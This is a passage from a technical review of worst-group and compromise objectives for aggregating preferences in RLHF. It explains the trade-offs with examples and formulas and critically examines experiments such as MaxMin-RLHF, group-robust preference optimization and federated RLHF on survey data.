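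Overall error rose as the highest group error fell, slowly at first and then faster. The same pattern appeared when Diana and colleagues predicted which of 45,211 bank customers would open a term deposit, with customers grouped by job. This is partly because they allow random mixtures of models. Mixing two models gives every point on the line between them, so the best achievable curve never rises above a straight line joining two of its points. The last bit of protection for the worst-off group tends to raise overall error the most.

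In their experiments with the COMPAS data on reoffending, the model with the lowest overall error wrongly predicted reoffending (a false positive) for about 37% of the non-reoffenders in the worst-affected group. Limiting that rate to 5% in every group gave an overall error of 39%, and lowering the limit to zero raised the overall error to 44%. A developer who looked only at the worst group's false positives would accept that increase in overall error, even though a model can reach zero false positives by predicting that nobody will reoffend.

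Unlike forcing equal errors, minimising the highest group error never requires making one group worse off unless a worse-served group benefits. Diana and colleagues compared the two methods on COMPAS, using 4,904 records, groups defined by race and by sex, and the same type of classifier for both. The minimax model's group errors ranged from 0.295 to about 0.325, while the equal-error model was worse for every group, with errors of 0.38 to 0.39. Some of that gap probably reflects the algorithm and the restricted type of model, because one could in principle equalise the errors at 0.325 by deliberately worsening the minimax model's predictions for the better-served groups. On the bicycle-hire data, this is how the two methods differed, with equality raising the errors for autumn and winter to the level of the worst season and helping no other season.

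These comparisons are good evidence for choosing minimax over equality, but weaker evidence of how much minimax lowers overall quality in preference learning. Their correct answers, like those for the waterbird photographs, aren't in dispute, so the trade-offs come only from limited models and imperfect information.

Worst-group training may also fail to help the groups it targets. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance over patient subpopulations* (2022), Stephen Pfohl and colleagues used hospital records to predict deaths, long stays and readmissions, and compared worst-case methods and other variants with ordinary training. With relatively few exceptions, no approach did better for the patient groups they examined than ordinary training on the full dataset. They suggest that improving on it may take more data from those groups or a less noisy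 prediction problem. The large gains on waterbird photographs came from a different situation, in which the networks had relied on a misleading background and could learn to ignore it. A developer should therefore find out why the model does badly on a group before adopting a worst-group objective.

### Compromises between the average and the minimum

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their max-min objective may be too conservative and propose mixing it with the average:

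$$L_\chi(\pi) = (1-\chi)\sum_{g} \mu_g L_g(\pi) + \chi \max_g L_g(\pi).$$

The total weight on group $g$ is $(1-\chi)\mu_g + \chi\alpha_g$, where $\mu_g$ is the group's fixed weight, $\alpha_g$ is its adaptive weight, and $\chi$ runs from 0 for the average objective to 1 for the worst-group objective. No group's weight can fall below $(1-\chi)\mu_g$, so a noisy or hostile group can't receive all the training weight.

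For the ten-group example, the same formula applies to scores, with the minimum in place of the maximum. With equal group weights, its value is $0.83 - 0.63\chi$ for A and $0.345 - 0.045\chi$ for B, so B wins only if $\chi$ is above about 0.83. At that point the policy switches abruptly from always answering A to always answering B, because both the average and the tenth group's score change linearly as the policy mixes the two.

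Another compromise averages over the worst-off fraction $q$ of groups or raters. Finance uses this measure for rare large losses and calls it conditional value at risk, or CVaR. For scores $F$, it equals

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(F) = \max_t\left\{\, t - \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(t - F,\, 0)\big] \right\}.$$

At $q = 1$ this is the plain average. At $q = 0.2$ it averages the lowest two of the ten groups, which gives $(0.2 + 0.9)/2 = 0.55$ for A and 0.325 for B. B wins only if $q$ is below about 0.12, when the average covers little more than the tenth group. The measure is equivalent to a worst-group objective that caps each group's weight at $1/q$ times its share. Capping weights at ten times a group's share to limit a hostile minority's influence is therefore the same as averaging over the worst-off 10% of raters.

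The power mean, which Xiong and Singh use, becomes the geometric mean, also called Nash welfare, as its exponent $p$ approaches 0. The geometric mean is 0.77 for A, from $0.9^{0.9} \times 0.2^{0.1}$, and 0.34 for B, so A wins easily. Unlike the mixture and CVaR, power means can lead to a gradual compromise when the policy may mix its answers. At $p = -3$ the policy answers A 55% of the time, and at $p = -10$ only 11%.

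*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) discusses another option, the average score minus $\alpha$ times the standard deviation of the scores. The table compares the four options on the pure responses A and B, with all ten groups weighted equally.

| Rule | Value of A | Value of B | B beats A when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, $\chi = 0.5$ | 0.52 | 0.32 | $\chi$ is above 0.83 |
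| Worst-off fraction, $q = 0.2$ | 0.55 | 0.33 | $q$ is below 0.12 |
| Nash welfare, $p = 0$ | 0.77 | 0.34 | $p$ is below −4.2 |
| Average minus spread, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.62 | 0.33 | $\alpha$ is above 2.5 |

Like forced equality but unlike the other rules, the last rule can make every group worse off to narrow the gap between them. If $\alpha$ is above about 6.3, it ranks the status quo, which gives every group 0.25, above B, which gives every group at least 0.3.

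Measuring inequality also requires more information than measuring the average. Ge and colleagues assume that each voter's utility is a linear function of a response's features and that the developer can choose which comparisons to ask about. One comparison per anonymous voter is then enough to find the response with the highest average utility, but not to learn how widely utilities vary. Two comparisons per voter are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, as is one comparison that also records whether the preference is strong.

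If each person is asked about only one prompt, the data can't show whether a model satisfies the same people every time. For example, half of a population wants A on one prompt, half wants C on another, and the model answers A and C. If the same people want both, they are satisfied twice and the rest never. If the two halves don't overlap, everyone gets one answer they want. The data are the same in both cases. Group labels partly solve this problem, because the developer can estimate each group's average separately, but the developer still can't see inequality within a group.

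Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, measured how much such compromises reduce overall quality when developers collect preference data. They started with a language model's guesses about which responses various simulated people would prefer, and could replace 20% of the guesses with correct labels. Each person's utility was the accuracy of their resulting labels. The method chose which guesses to replace by maximising a weighted sum of $U_i^{\rho}/\rho$, where $U_i$ is person $i$'s estimated utility plus a small constant. A lower $\rho$ gives more priority to people with inaccurate labels.

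With equal weights, lowering $\rho$ from 1 to −5 raised the utility of the worst-served tenth by only 0.08 to 0.29 percentage points across four datasets. When a randomly chosen tenth of the people had double weight, the same change raised the worst-served tenth's utility by 1.16 to 1.54 points and the overall average by 0.41 to 0.62, while the favoured group lost utility. The average rose because protecting the worst off offset the extra weight, which had pulled the budget away from where it was most useful.

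The choice of priorities hardly mattered after policy training. Ding and colleagues compared four settings on two datasets, and each measure of how well the policy predicted people's preferences varied by at most 0.13 points between settings. Their method beat choosing comparisons at random by at least 0.37 points. This suggests that giving moderate priority to the worst off can lower overall quality only slightly, but the setup contains little of the conflict between people that makes the loss larger. The policy receives a description of each simulated person and can answer each one differently, so people compete only for the labelling budget.

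### Who should set the parameter

Ordinary tuning can't find the right value of $\chi$, $q$ or $p$, because the choice of tuning metric already determines how to trade the average against the minimum. A developer who tunes $\chi$ for the highest average score will end up at or near 0, and one who tunes it for the highest minimum will end up at or near 1. Ramesh and colleagues leave the tuning to future work. Xiong and Singh suggest learning the exponent from preference data, but comparisons between responses show what people want for themselves. Finding out how they want conflicts with others resolved would require a separate question.

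Ding and colleagues let the weights on different users depend on the application. The developer of a tutoring product, for example, might give more weight to students who want Socratic guidance than to those who want brief answers. This makes sense for a product with a clear purpose, but less so for a general assistant. Their theory also shows that if only one allocation gives the worst-served person the highest possible utility, the objective selects it when $\rho$ is sufficiently negative, whatever weights the developer has assigned.

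The people affected can't settle the value of $\chi$ by voting for their own interests, because in the ten-group example nine groups want it below 0.83 and the tenth wants it above. Rawls and Harsanyi both imagined people choosing principles without knowing their own place in society, but Harsanyi thought such people would maximise the average, while Rawls thought they would protect the lowest position. The thought experiment doesn't determine $\chi$, but it suggests choosing the value before anyone knows which groups will benefit.

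A panel drawn from the groups could discuss the choice more easily as an exchange rate than as a value of $\chi$. With ten equally weighted groups and $\chi = 0.5$, a point for the lowest group counts as much as 11 points for any other. To justify B over A, it would have to count as much as about 50. The panel could accept a higher rate for medical advice than for formatting. It would also need to see sample responses from models trained at several settings, because a fall from 0.3 to 0.2 in a learned score means little without them.

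## What the language-model experiments tested and found

Researchers have trained several language models on worst-group objectives, mainly to test whether this helps groups that do poorly under an average objective. It often did, but they designed these experiments to show a benefit, and most left out the conditions under which a worst-group objective is expected to fail.

### Positive reviews and short reviews

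Chakraborty and colleagues first tested MaxMin-RLHF on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which they trained to write film reviews. They simulated two groups of raters. The majority supplied 80% of the comparisons and always picked the response that an automatic classifier rated more positive. The minority supplied 20% and always picked the shorter response. A policy trained on one pooled reward model wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while the max-min policy wrote positive, short reviews.

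The groups' preferences didn't conflict. The majority wanted positive reviews of any length and the minority wanted short reviews of any sentiment, so a short, positive review suited both groups.

Averaging should also have produced short, positive reviews. When two reviews are equally positive, the majority picks each half the time and the minority always picks the shorter one. The shorter review therefore wins $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 = 60\%$ of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41. At $\beta = 0.1$, a fully trained policy would favour the shorter review by about 58 to one. The long reviews probably had some other cause, such as too little training, a heavier penalty for drift, or a classifier that rated longer reviews as more positive. The experiment shows that max-min training can work where ordinary training fell short, but it provides little evidence about what happens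 when groups disagree.

The same is true of a small navigation task in the paper, in which a vehicle delivers goods to two groups on a grid. The max-min route served both groups.

### Opposite tastes in style

The second experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 simulated the raters. Here the groups did want opposite things. In the first pair, one group wanted answers that an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. The second pair set concise answers against very informative ones, and the third set friendly, funny answers against unfriendly ones. Each group had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. The clustering algorithm, which looked for two groups, sorted every user correctly within four rounds. The task was easy because all the users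 in a group followed the same one-line instruction.

Chakraborty and colleagues then tested how a single reward model's accuracy changes as one group outnumbers the other. When the groups were equal in size, the model correctly predicted 67% of the choices of the group that wanted simple answers and 70% of the other group's. When the first group outnumbered the second ten to one, the figures were 72% and 42%, so the model did worse than chance for the minority. Its overall accuracy fell from 69% to 57% on the test, which counts both groups equally, but stayed at 69% when weighted by the groups' shares of the training data.

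For the final comparison, GPT-4 judged each policy's answers against those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts. The table shows the trained policy's win rate, in per cent, by each group's standard. The ratios give the mix of users behind each single reward model, and the first group in each pair is the larger one.

| Training | Simple | Expert | Concise | Informative | Friendly | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
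| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.50 | 60.00 | 54.50 | 56.00 | 57.78 | 55.56 |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.00 | 51.97 | 53.73 | 54.00 | 55.85 | 52.62 |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 57.78 | 44.00 | 55.55 | 51.72 | 55.56 | 48.89 |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 54.81 | 48.00 | 52.14 | 49.40 | 58.06 | 46.67 |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.11 | 45.08 | 53.96 | 45.98 | 56.00 | 45.00 |

MaxMin-RLHF raised the smaller group's win rate by 10 to 15 points compared with the 10:1 policies. The larger group's win rate was at most about one point lower than under any of the single-reward policies.

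The sample is too small to support that conclusion. With 50 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, and the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 10 points if the judgments are independent. (Several of the rates are impossible with 50 single judgments, so the actual number must have differed somewhat.) Averaged over the three pairs, the smaller group's gain over the 10:1 policies is 11.8 points with a standard error of about 6, which is suggestive, but the experiment could easily have missed a loss of several points for the larger group. Distinguishing a 3-point difference from zero by two standard errors would take about 2,200 prompts per policy.

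The comparison also varies both the objective and the balance of the training data. The paper describes only an even split of users for MaxMin-RLHF, while three of the four single-reward policies were trained on skewed data. The fairest baseline is therefore the single-reward policy trained on a 1:1 split. Against it, the smaller group's average gain shrinks to 4.3 points, less than one standard error. Nearly two-thirds of the apparent benefit could come from balancing the data, which doesn't require a worst-group objective.

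If the two groups judged only by opposite standards and every comparison had a winner, their win rates would add up to 100%, because any answer that won with one group would lose with the other. The totals for the 10:1 policies are within about a point of 100%. The totals for MaxMin-RLHF are between 110% and 118%, so the groups' scores were less opposed than their instructions. Perhaps the max-min policies improved in ways that both groups valued, or GPT-4's judgments partly reflected general quality whatever instruction it was given.

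### Survey answers from five countries

Ramesh and colleagues began with simulations of two groups choosing among eight responses, with a total of 300 comparisons. The groups differed in size (20% and 80% of the data), in difficulty, or in both. To make one group harder to learn, the researchers had it compare similar responses, while the other group compared very different ones. Over 20 runs, group-robust preference optimization gave the worst-served group a lower validation loss than ordinary training did. It also beat weighting by group size, most clearly when the groups differed in both size and difficulty.

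The response with the higher reward always won in these simulations, so neither group gave inconsistent answers. Near-ties can keep a group's loss high for a long time, much as noise does, but further training can still reduce that loss. The simulations therefore test whether the method helps a group that is slow to learn, and are much weaker evidence about whether it helps a noisy group.

The researchers varied the mixing parameter $\chi$ from 0, which here meant weighting each group by its size, to 1, the pure worst-group objective. As $\chi$ increased, the worst group's loss fell but the average loss rose.

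The language-model experiment used Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, and a collection of international opinion surveys. The survey data covered Nigeria (572 items), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). Each prompt named the country, gave a question with lettered options, and asked for the best response. The model first learned to give each country's most popular answer. It was then trained with either ordinary preference training or the worst-group version, both using the squared loss.

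Averaged over five runs, worst-group training reduced the highest loss for any country, raised accuracy for the worst-served country, and narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served countries. The group weights moved toward two countries that the model had handled poorly from the start, as intended. Ramesh and colleagues plot the loss for each country but don't report whether the average across countries improved.

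The prompt named the country, so the policy was group-aware and no country had to give up its preferred answer. The experiment shows that adaptive weights can direct training toward countries where the model lags, but it can't show what a worst-group objective does when groups that disagree must share one answer.

The survey experiment also lacks a comparison with weighting by group size, the simple correction that did nearly as well in the simulations where only size differed. Each test set was a tenth of the country's items, about 31 for China and 71 for Japan, so an accuracy of 75% would have a standard error of about 8 points for China and 5 for Japan. Repeating the training averages out some of the randomness between runs, but it doesn't make up for having so few test questions.

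The researchers acknowledge that minimax methods often help the worst group at the expense of the average or the best-served group, and that their own method requires knowing the groups in advance.

### Protecting the worst criterion

Other work applies the worst-case idea when the model answers, without retraining it. In *Group Robust Best-of-K Decoding of Language Models for Pluralistic Alignment* (Yoon, Bankes and colleagues, 2024), the model writes $K$ responses to a prompt, several reward models score each one, and the method returns the response whose lowest score is highest. Each reward model represents a criterion, such as harmlessness, helpfulness or conciseness, rather than a group of people.

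The reasoning is that developers rarely know how much weight a user puts on each criterion. Suppose one response scores 0.9 for harmlessness, 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.8 for conciseness, while another scores 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5. The first has the higher average, 0.7 against 0.6, but the method picks the second because it gives every user at least 0.5, however they weight the criteria. A user who cares only about helpfulness would get 0.4 from the first.

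As with learned rewards for groups, this guarantee makes sense only if the scores share a scale. Yoon and colleagues used best-of-$K$ selection to demonstrate how the objective behaves. This method takes a lot of compute because it generates $K$ full responses to return one, and they suggest looking for more practical algorithms.

A later method from much the same team steers the model as it generates text. In *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2026) tested it with up to ten objectives and found that it consistently beat the alternatives on worst-case reward and win rate. So did a distilled model trained to imitate the method's output. These results are encouraging for balancing criteria, but they don't bear on several of the problems that arise with groups of people, who can lie about their preferences or open fake accounts.

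### Minimum, average and adaptive scores

More direct comparisons of the objectives came from federated learning, where each group keeps its data and sends the server only scores. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) used the same international surveys as Ramesh and colleagues and treated each country as a group. The shared policy, a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, predicted how "a typical group" would answer. The prompt didn't name a country, so every country scored the same prediction.

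The researchers compared four ways to turn the countries' scores into one reward: the average, the minimum, the maximum, and an adaptive rule of their own. The adaptive rule gives group $g$ the weight

$$\alpha_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/T}}{\sum_{g'} e^{(1-h_{g'})/T}}, \qquad T = 0.1,$$

where $h_g$ reflects how well the policy has served the group so far. A group whose past score is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight. All the groups keep some influence, and the rule switches to a plain average once their scores are nearly equal.

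In one task, the policy ranked the four answers to each question from most to least popular. The score below runs from 0 to 1 and gives credit for each answer in the right position, with more credit for the top positions. A random ranking would average 0.25.

| Reward used in training | Average over countries | Worst-served country |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 |
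| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| None (supervised training only) | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Of the four rewards, training on the minimum produced the lowest score for the worst-served country, slightly below training on the maximum. According to the paper's discussion, the adaptive rule protected the worst-served country best, with a score of 0.61 for that country. However, the results table lists 0.61 as the average, and the worst-served country's best score came from plain averaging. The table gives no margins of error, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may be noise.

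One likely reason for the poor result is that Srewa and colleagues took the minimum separately for each question, whereas MaxMin-RLHF finds the group with the lowest average over many prompts. These objectives can select different policies. Suppose one policy scores 1 and 0 with the first country on two questions, and 0 and 1 with the second country. Another policy scores 0.4 with both countries on both questions. The first policy averages 0.5 for each country, but its minimum on each question is 0, so a per-question minimum selects the second policy, which averages only 0.4 for each country. The result in the table is evidence against this stricter rule, and only indirectly against worst-group objectives in general.

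The minimum sometimes did better than the average and the adaptive rule. In one experiment, the policy learned to predict the share of people choosing each answer, with a reward based on Kullback-Leibler divergence. The researchers also measured how well its predictions ranked the answers, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. The worst-served country scored 0.33 under the minimum, 0.29 under the average and 0.18 under the adaptive rule.

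Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki repeated the comparison in *APPA* (April 2026) with a revised adaptive rule. They used three models of 0.6 to 3 billion parameters and added a survey of demographic groups in the United States. The earlier rule reverted to averaging when an index of equality between groups reached 0.9. On two of the measures in the 2025 study, the index was at least 0.97 before reward training began, so the adaptive rule must have amounted to plain averaging in those tests. The revised rule raised the threshold to 0.99.

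When the policy predicted answer shares in the international surveys, the adaptive rule beat both the minimum and the average for all three models, in both average score and the score for the worst-served country. With Gemma, it scored 0.861 on average and 0.843 for the worst-served country, where 1 is a perfect match. Across all the tests, the rule improved the worst group's score by up to 28% over averaging.

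The results for American demographic groups were more mixed. When the Llama model ranked answers, training on the minimum gave the worst-served group a score of 0.294, compared with 0.285 under the adaptive rule, but the average was 0.434 instead of 0.499. The drop in the average was about seven times the worst group's gain. But when the smallest model predicted answer shares, training on the minimum gave the higher average, 0.823 compared with 0.780. Srewa and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity.

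These studies probably understate how much groups disagree. For all three models, the adaptive rule left the worst-served country's score less than 0.02 below the average, even though every country's score was based on the same prediction. The 2025 paper notes that the survey may be relatively easy to reconcile across groups. The scores also compare the policy with another model's estimates of each group's answers, and that model may have smoothed out real differences.

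### Which failures could these experiments have revealed?

The table covers the four designs with reported results for groups of raters. "Federated surveys" refers to both studies by Srewa and colleagues.

| Failure | Film reviews | Opposite styles | Five countries | Federated surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A noisy group dominates | No | No | No | No |
| An arbitrary zero point decides | Partly | Partly | No | No |
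| A group is too small to learn from | No | No | Slightly | No |
| Hostile raters take over | No | No | No | No |
| One group blocks the others | No | No | No | Partly |
| Raters misreport | No | No | No | No |
| Overall quality falls | No | Weakly | Partly | Yes |

None of the experiments made one group's choices noisier than another's. A fixed rule determined every choice in the film-review experiment, and users with the same style preference shared an instruction. In the five-country experiment, the researchers treated each country's most popular answer as unanimous. The federated studies kept the disagreement within countries but scored the policy on how well it reproduced that disagreement. The policy could therefore score perfectly even for a country split evenly between two answers, so the score behaved like regret and had no noise floor. A direct test would randomise some of one group's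 choices in the style experiment and measure how often training selects that group.

An arbitrary zero point can affect only MaxMin-RLHF, because it compares separately learned rewards. Its film reviews were both positive and short, which suggests that each group was the worst-off at some point in training and that the zero points happened to be close enough. Chakraborty and colleagues don't report which group had the lowest reward during training. Adding a constant to one reward model and retraining the policy would show how much the zero point matters.

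In the film-review experiment, the minority made up a fifth of a large dataset. The style groups in the MaxMin-RLHF experiment were equal in size, and even China had 309 survey items. Only the later tests by Mukherjee and colleagues included a minority as small as 1%.

A group can block what everyone else wants only if it remains the worst off under both competing answers. That couldn't happen in the film reviews, where one answer suited everyone, or in the five-country survey, where each country got its own answer. The style experiment had a dispute and a shared policy, but its two groups mirrored each other, so neither could block the other. A veto would have required a third group that scored everything low. In the federated surveys, one unusual country could in principle have held back the rest. That could explain the lower average under the minimum, but so could the per-question minimum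 making training less effective.

No experiment included a rater who tried to damage the model or exaggerated a preference. Adding one would have been easy in the style experiment, where GPT-4 followed whatever instructions it was given. Instructing a few of the 60 training users to pick the less accurate response would have shown whether the clustering step puts attackers in their own group.

The policies in all four designs had at most 7 billion parameters. None of the papers describes a deployed model trained on a worst-group objective, and no developer appears to have announced one. But companies publish little about how they combine raters' judgments, so one could be using such an objective without outsiders knowing.
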